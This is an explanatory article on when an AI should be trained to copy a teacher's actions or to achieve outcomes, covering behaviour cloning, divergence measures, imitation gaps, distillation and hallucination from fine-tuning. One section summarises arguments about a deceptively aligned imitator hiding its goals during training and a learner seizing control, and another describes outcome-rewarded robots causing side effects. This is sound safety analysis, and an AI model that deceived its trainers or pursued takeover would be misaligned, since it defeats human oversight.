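# Rewarding outcomes instead of copying actions when an AI's abilities differ from its teacher's

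## Learning from a teacher: copying actions and reproducing results

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an AI system, the learner, learns a task from examples given by a demonstrator, who is usually a person but can be another machine. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in front of a robot in about three seconds, and the robot, which has a slower gripper, needs about ten seconds to build the same stack. Its engineers could train it to match the person's movements, which the gripper cannot keep up with, or to produce a standing stack using whatever movements the gripper can manage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay on whether an AI that does what its user would do could be both safe and useful.

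Action copying means training the learner to output what the demonstrator did in the same situation. An outcome target is a training goal that specifies what the learner should bring about in the world, whatever actions it uses. If the learner and demonstrator have the same body, speed and information, the choice between the two matters little, because the same actions in the same situations tend to have the same results. If their abilities differ, copying the demonstrator's actions may not reproduce its results.

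Copying people is more common in machine learning than the name "imitation learning" suggests. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and that translation systems copy human translators. He named reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions.

### States, actions and rewards

Both approaches use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions one step at a time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the model's parts roughly as follows.

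- A state, s, is a snapshot of everything the learner needs in order to choose its next move. For the block robot this includes the positions of the blocks and the angles and velocities of the arm's joints.
- An action, a, is what the learner does at one time step. It can be as small as a torque on one motor or as large as "pick up the red block".
- A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.
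- A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A recorded demonstration is a trajectory.
- A reward is a number attached to a state or an action that measures how desirable it is.

The model also includes p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability can differ between bodies even when the action has the same name. For example, "close the gripper" may lift a block when a strong, fast hand does it and drop the block when a weak one does.

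### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of action copying is behaviour cloning. Engineers record demonstrations, cut them into pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there, and fit a policy to the pairs much as they would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. When the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, the loss on each pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action:

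ℓ(s, a) = −ln π(a | s)

A policy that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. For continuous actions such as joint torques, engineers commonly use the squared distance between the predicted action and the demonstrated one. Neither loss measures whether the blocks ended up stacked. Behaviour cloning assumes, as Santana states, that the demonstrator acts optimally, so the right action for a state can be read off the data. It needs only a fixed set of recordings and no trial and error.

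Language models learn this way too. Developers first train a model to predict text in general. Many then fine-tune it on examples in which a person follows written instructions. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, classes this fine-tuning as imitation learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

### Reinforcement learning

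In reinforcement learning nobody has to show the learner what to do. It tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Santana gives the example of a maze where each step subtracts 1 point, so the shortest path scores best, and of a sparser scheme that gives 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 10 for hitting an obstacle. The block robot could receive 1 point when the stack stands and nothing otherwise. With γ set to 1, it would then receive the same total reward whether stacking took ten seconds or three.

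That reward is an outcome target, but reinforcement learning can also use rewards that depend on actions rather than states. Christiano mentions the option of having a person rate how well the learner's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, then training the learner to maximise the rating. Whether a target is an outcome target depends on what is rewarded, not on the algorithm that maximises the reward.

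Reinforcement learning also has drawbacks. Trial and error requires many interactions with the environment, which can damage a physical robot or anything near it. Someone also has to supply the reward, and Christiano observed in 2016 that outside simple, well-defined domains it was already hard to write one that produced the desired behaviour. One response is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as a move from asking how an expert solves a task to asking why the expert behaves that way.

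### Measuring how close a copy is

"The closest copy" needs a definition of distance, and the usual one is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. It measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

In Santana's example, a robot meets an obstacle 70% of the time and a clear path 30% of the time. A model of the world that assigns these outcomes chances of 60% and 40% has a divergence from the truth of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. A model that assigns each a 50% chance is a worse approximation, with a divergence of 0.082. A perfect model would have a divergence of zero.

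Two properties of the formula matter for imitation. First, the divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something possible under P. If the model rules out a clear path that has probability 0.3 under P, the formula divides 0.3 by zero. Second, swapping the two distributions can change the divergence. When P is "always an obstacle" and Q is the 70/30 split, the divergence is only ln(1/0.7), about 0.36.

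Behaviour cloning minimises this divergence, with the demonstrator as P and the learner as Q. The divergence is the sum of a term that depends only on the demonstrator, which training cannot change, and the average of −ln π(a | s), which is the cloning loss. Osa and Ota (2026) state this equivalence in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* when describing how engineers train robots that act on camera images.

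### How abilities can differ

The block robot cannot do what its demonstrator does because its gripper is too slow. Another robot's gripper might have too few fingers or too short a reach. Such a difference in shape, joints, strength, speed or sensors is called an embodiment gap. Christiano expects such shortfalls to persist even in very capable systems, since a machine that is superhuman in many respects may still be unable to match people in others.

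A learner may also be able to do more than its demonstrator. CeSIA's textbook calls the result underachieving: the loss rewards only agreement with the demonstrator, so a model gets no reward for using patterns it finds in the data that the demonstrator missed. Christiano thought this problem manageable, because a person could produce the demonstrations with help from another AI system, and the learner would then copy the pair instead of the unaided person.

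A teacher's pace can be too slow or too fast for a robot. People work more slowly when they move a robot by remote control than when they hold the gripper directly, and novices hesitate. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes how policies trained on such recordings inherit the slow pace. Engineers can borrow the timing of people who perform similar motions faster, but a natural human pace may exceed the robot's limits on velocity, acceleration or torque. Running the policy faster also causes problems, because the arm responds differently to commands at higher speed. This changes what its cameras and sensors register, so the policy has to act on inputs unlike its training data. *SAIL* (2025), a system built to handle both effects, ran up to 3.2 times faster than the demonstrations across seven tasks on two physical robots.

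Osa and Ota's experiments show how much timing alone can matter, even when a robot moves through the right positions in the right order. They trained a two-armed robot by imitation to store pens, which required passing a pen from one hand to the other. When the robot alternated between computing its actions and moving, it succeeded in 30% of trials. Running computation and movement in parallel sped up the arms and raised success to 63%, without changing how the policy was trained. Smoother commands, and a rule that sped the robot up only when its successive predictions agreed, raised success to 83%. Skipping commands at a uniform rate reduced it to zero. Osa and Ota suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test separately, that slow gripping left the pen loosely held and caused the handover to fail.

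The remaining difference is in what the demonstrator and the learner see and know. Researchers call this the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving cars, defines it as a case in which the two have different observation functions, so the same state of the world produces different inputs for each. The gap does harm in cases where the demonstrator's policy, which is the best one given what the demonstrator sees, is not the best one given what the learner sees.

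Suppose a person can see which of two cups hides a block and always reaches for that cup, while the robot's camera shows two identical cups. If the block is under each cup half the time, the robot can best imitate the person by reaching left or right with equal probability. Its cloning loss at that step is then ln 2, about 0.69, and more demonstrations will not lower it. *RAIL* (2026) makes the general point that whenever a learner cannot tell apart states in which its teacher acts differently, the lowest achievable imitation loss stays above zero.

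The robot would do better to lift a cup and look, but the person never needed to, so no recording shows it. According to *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), naive copying goes wrong here because the learner needs to explore and the demonstrations never show exploring. CeSIA's textbook describes the same failure in conversation. A person who already has the relevant background knowledge asks few questions. A language model that copies this habit without having the knowledge also asks few questions, and instead invents facts in the same confident tone.

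### Language models as learners

Robotics has always had to deal with differences in ability between teacher and learner, but for language models these differences became pressing as the models improved. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. When a model can already complete a task in its own way, it is no longer obvious that it should be trained to copy a recording of a human expert.

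AI agents are also typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they look fewer things up. Training a model to reproduce a human's sequence of edits and searches would teach it steps it doesn't need.

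The advantage is uneven. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises these results from a report in MIT Technology Review, connects the pattern to training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A model can therefore exceed its human teachers on some tasks and fall short on others, usually those where outcomes are hardest to reward. Developers also have intermediate options, such as giving feedback on each step of a model's work (process supervision) instead of only on the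 final result (outcome supervision).

Training a learner to reproduce a result instead of the demonstrator's actions also removes a safeguard. Christiano describes a perfect copycat as appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A robot rewarded for a standing stack of blocks might sweep a glass off the table on its way to the blocks, or wedge them against a wall so that they cannot fall, and still receive the reward. Engineers who train a learner whose abilities differ from its teacher's therefore need to know when to make the outcome the target instead of the actions, and what they lose by doing so.

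## Why the closest copy of a teacher's actions can fail at the task

In the block-stacking example from Christiano's Arbital essay, the person builds the stack quickly in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block goes on. The robot can stack only slowly, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Christiano argued that, on many natural definitions of "best", the robot's best copy of the person is to fail every time.

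### Scoring the robot's options

Suppose every trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person produces fast stacks with probability 0.95 and collapses with probability 0.05. The robot produces slow stacks with probability p and collapses with probability 1 − p, and its designers choose p. A collapse is the only thing both of them can do, so the chance that they do the same thing in a pair of independent trials is

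0.05 × (1 − p)

The robot agrees with the person most often when p is zero, so a designer who wants as much agreement as possible should build a robot that always drops the blocks.

KL divergence gives the same answer when it measures how badly the person's behaviour stands in for the robot's:

D(robot‖human) = p ln(p/0) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/0.05]

The person never stacks slowly, so the first term is infinite for any p above zero. At p = 0, that term is zero and the rest equals ln 20, about 3.0.

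Christiano also considered how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. Suppose a judge watches one trial, which is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and states a probability that it was the person's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much watching the trial helps the judge. It is the average KL divergence of the robot's and the person's distributions from their midpoint, and it is always finite. This divergence is also lowest when the robot always fails.

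| Measure | Robot always fails (p = 0) | Robot stacks slowly 95% of the time | Robot always stacks slowly (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both do the same thing | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| D(robot‖human) | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| D(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last two rows give Christiano's claim less support. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence D(human‖robot), which is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person makes fast stacks and the robot cannot. The cloning loss therefore favours neither failure nor slow stacking. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It stays at 0.95 for every p up to 0.95, so a judge who only has to say whether the robot or the person acted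 is right 97.5% of the time throughout. In practice, a cloned robot's behaviour depends on how its training approximates a target it cannot reach, as Christiano also concludes.

None of these measures favors slow stacking, because they all count a slow stack as no closer to a fast stack than a collapse is. One suggestion in online discussion of the essay was to use a distance that counts some mismatches as smaller than others. If the distance is 1 between a collapse and a stack but only 0.1 between a slow stack and a fast one, the robot's total mismatch falls from 0.95 at p = 0 to 0.095 at p = 0.95. This distance favors slow stacking, but someone must first decide that speed matters much less than whether the stack stands, and that decision is already part of specifying an outcome. Choosing a distance is also harder for written answers, where no obvious one separates the differences that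 matter from those that don't.

### Matching a success rate and succeeding

Suppose the designers ignore speed and record only whether the blocks end up stacked. The person stacks them in 95% of trials, so the robot matches the person's record exactly at p = 0.95, where the divergence is zero in both directions. This robot is useful, but if it can stack the blocks every time, an exact match requires it to fail on purpose in one trial out of twenty.

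The cloning direction of KL divergence penalizes even a robot that always succeeds. Such a robot gives zero probability to the collapses that the person sometimes produces, so D(human‖robot) is infinite again. In the other direction, the divergence is only ln(1/0.95), about 0.05. If the robot instead earns one point for each standing stack, its best policy is to succeed every time (p = 1).

"Reproducing the outcome" can therefore mean matching how often each result occurs, failures included, or achieving the intended result as often as possible. The second goal requires knowing which result the person wanted, and counting results is not enough to determine that. In the block example, the intended result is the more frequent one, but a golfer who sinks only one long putt in ten is still trying to sink every one.

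A learner that cannot match its teacher also needs to know which of its own errors do the most harm. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) concludes that a learner that cannot replicate an expert everywhere has to interact with its environment to discover which mistakes do serious harm and lead to further mistakes. The paper recommends practising from states that the learner's own good policies can reach, as well as from states on the expert's path, because the expert may succeed on a path where the learner would fail.

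### Copying a person or copying a team

Christiano's essay proposes that the person operate the robot by remote control, so that their outputs have the same format. The person would then be using the robot's slow gripper, and the recordings would show blocks being stacked slowly. One reader asked whether this resolved the block example, if the example was only about a physical limitation. Another replied that a learner can fall short for other reasons even when its body permits the right behaviour. The network may be too small, there may be too little data, or training may settle on a mediocre solution. Not all of these problems would push the learner towards the person's particular failures.

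Christiano answered that the essay was mostly motivated by a different case, copying an "amplified" agent. In iterated amplification, a training scheme he had proposed, a person solves problems with the help of AI assistants, and a new AI learns to do what the whole team does. Copies of that AI then assist the person in the next round. The team gets stronger each round, so a model of fixed size eventually cannot match it. Copying a human–AI team was also Christiano's answer to the worry that an imitator would be no better than an unaided person. But the more capable the team becomes, the more likely the learner is to end up like the robot, unable to match its teacher.

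Another view in the discussion was that the problem would arise sooner, because AI would probably become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it could imitate a person exactly. Experiments on language models have since found problems with both kinds of teacher.

### What remains of the safety case

Copying is appealing because a perfect copycat would do only what its user would do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) uses this idea to argue that an advanced imitator probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, whereas an advanced imitator "will likely imitate humans well".

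Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some process inside the imitator hijacking its behaviour. One is that pursuing a goal optimally is a simpler idea than pursuing it as a person would, so the imitator might learn the optimal version, which could include taking over the world. They reply that no human action looks like that, and that a system able to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. Another, the deceptive alignment argument, is that an inner process with its own goals could imitate people during training to protect itself, then pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this process would only be approving a prediction made elsewhere in the network, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful, though they do not consider this point conclusive.

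The main argument depends on good imitation, which a learner with different abilities may not be able to achieve. A robot that minimises the KL divergence D(robot‖human) keeps the guarantee, because doing anything the person never does carries an infinite penalty, but this robot never stacks the blocks. Behaviour cloning instead minimises D(human‖robot), which penalises failing to do what the person does. If a learner behaves exactly like the person 99% of the time and does something no person would ever do the other 1%, this divergence is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A learner can therefore have a low cloning loss and still occasionally behave in ways wholly unlike the demonstrator.

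This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's claim, which is only that imitation is probably safe. A clumsy copy can fail in ordinary ways, and nothing in the block example pushes the robot towards seizing power. But the argument for safety can no longer rest only on the claim that the imitator "does only what people do". Someone also has to examine the errors that a particular learner makes. Critics have also pointed out that nobody has data on how a person would behave after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else, so we may not be able to tell from human behaviour what a faithful imitator would do with that power.

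The block robot's designers would not even want the guarantee, because they want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano's fallback was to maximise a score for either results or actions, and he then looked for ways to repair direct imitation. Developers of language models commonly combine a reward with a penalty for behaving differently from a learned imitator, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this does not reliably preserve the guarantee either.

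### When the teacher can see what the learner cannot

Copying can fail even when the teacher and learner have identical bodies, because the teacher may have information that the learner lacks. This problem is called the imitation gap. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* gives the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle.

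Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out that a perfectly trained imitator learns the average of the teacher's actions over everything it cannot see. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it and opens with a code that the agent can find only by trial and error. The other three need no code, but only one hides a reward of 2, and the other two hide −2 each. The teacher knows which door hides the 2 and opens it every time. The learner doesn't know, so it copies the teacher by picking one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to learn the code, which the teacher never enters.

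Copying the teacher first and switching to rewards later makes things worse here. The learner has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The sensible policy is to walk one way until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, left in half the trials and right in the other half. A learner that copies the teacher moves left or right at random at every step until it can see an end. If the ends are ten squares from the start and the agent can see one square ahead, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, while walking in one direction takes nine.

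One remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra network to predict the teacher's action from what the learner can see. The learner copies the teacher where that prediction is confident and learns from reward elsewhere. Across a suite of simulated tasks, ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two. It needs a reward, whereas *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* combines the demonstrations with prior assumptions about how much to penalize exploration.

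The same problem arises in language models when developers use a model as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model attempts a problem, and another copy, which also has the written solution, rates every possible next word or word-piece along the way. Training then pulls the student towards the teacher's ratings. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved that the student's best response is again an average, and that the lowest loss it can reach is

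I(A; R | Z)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the hidden solution R reveals about the teacher's next choice A beyond what the student's view Z reveals. It equals ln 2 in the example of the block hidden under one of two cups.

To find out where the hidden solution mattered, Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's attempts partway and had the model continue with and without the solution. On attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The advantage on failed attempts shrank from 40 percentage points to 17 in a 4-billion-parameter version, so the hidden solution helped the larger model less. Even so, about 70% of training updates fell on attempts that never reached a correct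 answer.

Hossain and colleagues then trained models to copy the teacher only along attempts with correct final answers. This raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points at each of three model sizes. The standard method's gain fell from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest. Like ADVISOR, their method copies the teacher selectively, but the selection depends on whether the final answer is correct.

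The direction of the divergence affects how the student goes wrong. Hossain and colleagues minimised the average divergence from teacher to student, which tends to make the student less certain. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses training in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises the student for choices to which the teacher gives low probability. A teacher that has the answer is nearly certain at every step, and its student learns to show the same certainty without having the answer.

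Sometimes the learner could obtain the missing information but never learns to look for it. In experiments on image questions, *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gave it a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. The student's image already contained everything in the close-up. But the relevant detail made up a median of 68% of the teacher's visual input and only 1.1% of the student's, and the close-up alone raised the model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%. Copying the teacher's answers does not train the student to zoom in, and in practice makes it less likely to do so.

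### Training on facts a model does not know

People who write example answers for language models inevitably use facts that the models have not learned. Researchers had long conjectured that copying such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S model. They put each question to the model many times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

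The model learned unknown facts slowly, and the damage appeared only as it learned them. When it was trained only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 25.8% after 50 passes through the data, when it had memorised all the facts. On test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the same two points. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

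That result fits the conjecture that the model learns to guess, since training rewards it for answering whether or not it has the knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models and found a different main cause. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the model were learning to guess, both kinds should have reduced its accuracy on older facts by similar amounts, because it knew neither beforehand. After a million new facts, the realistic names had reduced that accuracy by 39 percentage points, and the codes by no more than 4. The new facts seem to have interfered with stored facts about similar names.

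Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss without removing the unknown facts. In their main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on older facts by about 15 points. Adding a penalty when the model's outputs moved away from those of an earlier version cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

Those experiments measured whether a model forgets what it knew, not how it responds to questions about subjects it never knew well, where a habit of guessing would do the most harm. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to measuring this, using longer answers. They quizzed a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on each factual claim in the replies from a set of crowd-written conversations. By their test, the model did not know roughly a fifth of the claims. They then built three training sets with the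 same prompts and the same number of refusals. The model knew all of the remaining factual claims in the first set, half in the second and none in the third.

When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known claims gave answers in which 51.8% of claims were supported by evidence, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two models. On a broader set of subjects, the three models scored 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. The models differed most in how often they declined to write a biography. The one trained on known claims declined 214 times, the one trained on a mix 13 times and the one trained on unknown claims 4 times. All three had seen the same number of refusals in training, so this difference is better evidence for a learned habit of guessing than the forgetting experiments provide.

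The cautious model was more accurate but gave less information. Across all the biographies, it made 2,679 supported claims, compared with 4,268 for the mixed model. The training answers also differed in how many claims they contained, which Becker and colleagues did not control. The mixed model did about as badly as the one trained on only unknown claims, so removing half of the unfamiliar material from a dataset may achieve little.

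### Small models with much stronger teachers

Developers often train a small language model on reasoning written out by a larger one, a practice called distillation. The small model may be unable to carry out the teacher's method reliably, even if it has seen the same problem. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to the same mathematics problems, using either short solutions or long ones with a lot of checking and reconsidering. The five models with 7 billion parameters or more all did better with long solutions, while the five with 3 billion or fewer all did better with short ones. Averaged over five tests, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 73.0 with long solutions and 59.3 with short ones, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 27.0 with long solutions and 34.2 with short ones.

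Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, studied why training on long solutions does harm. After training on 8,000 of them, a model with 1 billion parameters kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy. Across the Qwen models they tested, the share of answers in which the model stopped to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%, and the answers became much longer. The models had learned to imitate the wording of careful reasoning, including repeated uses of "wait", before they could check their work, and each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. On simple arithmetic, one larger model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy dropped by 30%.

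More data helped some models more than others. A model with 14 billion parameters first dipped from 50% to 45%, but was well above 50% after 16,000 examples. Two of the smallest models had not recovered after 220,000 examples. One fell from 14% to 11%, and the other from 24% to 15%.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiments of Li and colleagues and compared the results with the students' scores before training, which the original experiments had not done. In most cases, copying either teacher made the student worse. Much of the apparent advantage of simpler teachers was that they did less damage, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these experiments that weak learners always need weak teachers.

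Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the students had a lot to learn, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Copying now helped on most tasks. A smaller teacher still had some advantage with the smallest students on 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped, but a teacher with shorter reasoning had an advantage on only 2 of 10. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so the counts are approximate.

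*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reports that training small models on long reasoning from strong ones has nonetheless become the main approach, but also that small students do not always gain from the strongest teacher. The problem persists when the teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts. In one comparison in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher, with 4 billion parameters, gave significantly worse guidance than its counterpart with 1.7 billion. The quality of the guidance depended on whether a teacher's ratings distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and the teacher that was best at solving the problems was not the best at making this distinction.

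## Choosing which effects count as the outcome

Any outcome target requires choosing which features to compare, and the same behaviour can be right or wrong depending on that choice. An engineer who rewards the block robot for any standing stack has decided that the stack's height matters, but not how fast the robot builds it, where it sits on the table or the order of its colours. If the person was sorting the blocks by colour, the robot can earn the full reward by stacking them in any order, without doing what the person did.

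### Actions, postures and effects

Roboticists treat this choice as part of the correspondence problem, the problem of working out what a learner should do to match a demonstrator with a different body. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe roughly this situation. The demonstrator starts in some state and passes through a series of subgoals. The learner starts in a corresponding state and has to find actions its own body can perform that lead through corresponding subgoals.

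In the mathematical version, a correspondence pairs the demonstrator's states with the learner's states, and sequences of the demonstrator's actions with sequences of the learner's. The pairing has to be consistent, so that corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The demonstration is then cut into k segments, and the learner tries to make the total error as small as possible:

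E = Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), summed from i = 1 to k

Here tᵢ is what the demonstrator does in segment i, yᵢ is the resulting state, and sᵢ and xᵢ are the learner's equivalents. If the error measure d ignores states, the learner is a mimic, judged only on its actions. Psychologists call it emulation when d ignores actions and compares only states. The number k sets the granularity. When k is 1 and d ignores actions, only the end result matters, and a larger k makes the learner follow more of the route.

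Nehaniv and Dautenhahn illustrate this with chess pieces, whose different rules of movement stand in for different bodies. Suppose a knight has to imitate a queen that moves three times in a zigzag. The knight can only approximate the queen's path, but it can match the queen's final position exactly, because a knight with enough moves can reach any square on an empty board. A bishop can match that position only if it is on a square of the bishop's colour.

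There may be several reasonable ways to match a pupil's actions to a teacher's. When a teacher facing a pupil raises her left arm, the pupil could raise the left arm too, or the right arm as in a mirror. Dolphins that imitate people use their tails in place of legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude that whether two behaviours match depends partly on the observer who compares them.

A later paper by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, separates three things a robot could match: actions, body states and effects on the world. A body state is a posture, written as a list of joint angles, and an action is a change from one posture to the next. Suppose a person's elbow goes from 10° to 70° while the robot's elbow starts at 40°. To match the person's final state, the robot moves its elbow by 30° and stops at 70°. To match the action, it moves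 by 60° and stops at 100°.

When the person and the robot have different numbers of joints, a table of weights can specify how much each human joint contributes to the target for each robot joint. Alissandrakis and colleagues used such tables to map a person's arms and legs onto the four legs of a robot dog, and in another version to control the dog's head and tail with the person's arms. The distance between two postures can also serve as a training signal. In *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) used such a distance as feedback in reinforcement learning to train one simulated arm to imitate another.

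None of these comparisons involves the objects the demonstrator moves. In most household jobs, people care about the objects, so the designer has to compare effects.

### One push of a cup, several targets

An effect metric measures how much the learner's effects differ from the demonstrator's. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues define several for objects on a flat surface.

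Suppose a table is 100 cm wide, and positions on it are distances in centimetres from the left edge and then from the front edge. A person pushes a cup 20 cm to the right, from (80, 30) to the table's edge at (100, 30). A plate is at (90, 50) and a jug is at (70, 50). On the robot's table, which is the same size, the cup starts at (50, 30), the plate is at (30, 50) and the jug is at (10, 50).

| Effect metric | What has to match | Where the robot's cup should go | Push required |
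|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | The cup's final place on the table | (100, 30) | 50 cm right |
| Relative displacement | The distance and direction of the push | (70, 30) | 20 cm right |
| Relative position | The cup's final place among the other objects | (40, 30) | 10 cm left |
| Mirror displacement | The push, reversed | (30, 30) | 20 cm left |

Only the first target puts the cup at the edge, and only because the tables are the same size. On a table 120 cm wide, the cup would stop 20 cm short. An engineer who thinks the push was meant to bring the cup to the edge needs another metric, the cup's distance from the edge. Using relative position also involves a less obvious choice. Alissandrakis and colleagues compare the angles of the triangle that the three objects form and ignore its size, so if the robot's plate and jug were twice as far apart, the cup would have to end up twice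 as far from the plate.

Turning the cup raises the same problem. Suppose the person also turns the handle from 0° to 90°, and the handle starts at 30° for the robot. The orientation metric requires the same final direction, so the robot turns the handle by 60°. The rotation metric requires the same amount of turning, which leaves the handle at 120°.

Averaging the metrics does not settle which effects count as the outcome. Weighting absolute position and relative displacement equally produces a push of 35 cm, which neither reaches the edge nor repeats the person's movement.

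Each metric suits certain tasks. When laying a table, absolute position works for the salad bowl, which belongs in the centre. Relative position and orientation work for the forks, which belong beside the plates and should point the right way. Relative displacement and rotation work for repeating a whole place setting at the next seat.

Absolute position, relative displacement and relative position give identical targets if all the objects start in the same places as in the demonstration. An engineer therefore can't tell from recordings made in one fixed layout which of these three metrics the person had in mind. Alissandrakis and colleagues' robot systems did not solve this problem, because the researchers chose the metrics by hand. They also concluded that matching results was more complicated than most people had acknowledged.

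### Which parts of a demonstration chimpanzees and children reproduce

Psychologists had already studied how animals and children make this choice. They use "emulation" to mean trying to reproduce the results of another's actions, and "imitation" to mean copying the form of the actions as well. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested whether the choice depends on being able to see how a task works.

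One experiment used a plastic box with one hole in the top and another in the front. A person uncovered the top hole and pushed a stick into it, but the stick only hit a barrier. The person then opened a door at the front, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out some food. The box came in an opaque version and a clear one, which let anyone watching see that the stick in the top hole never got near the tube holding the food.

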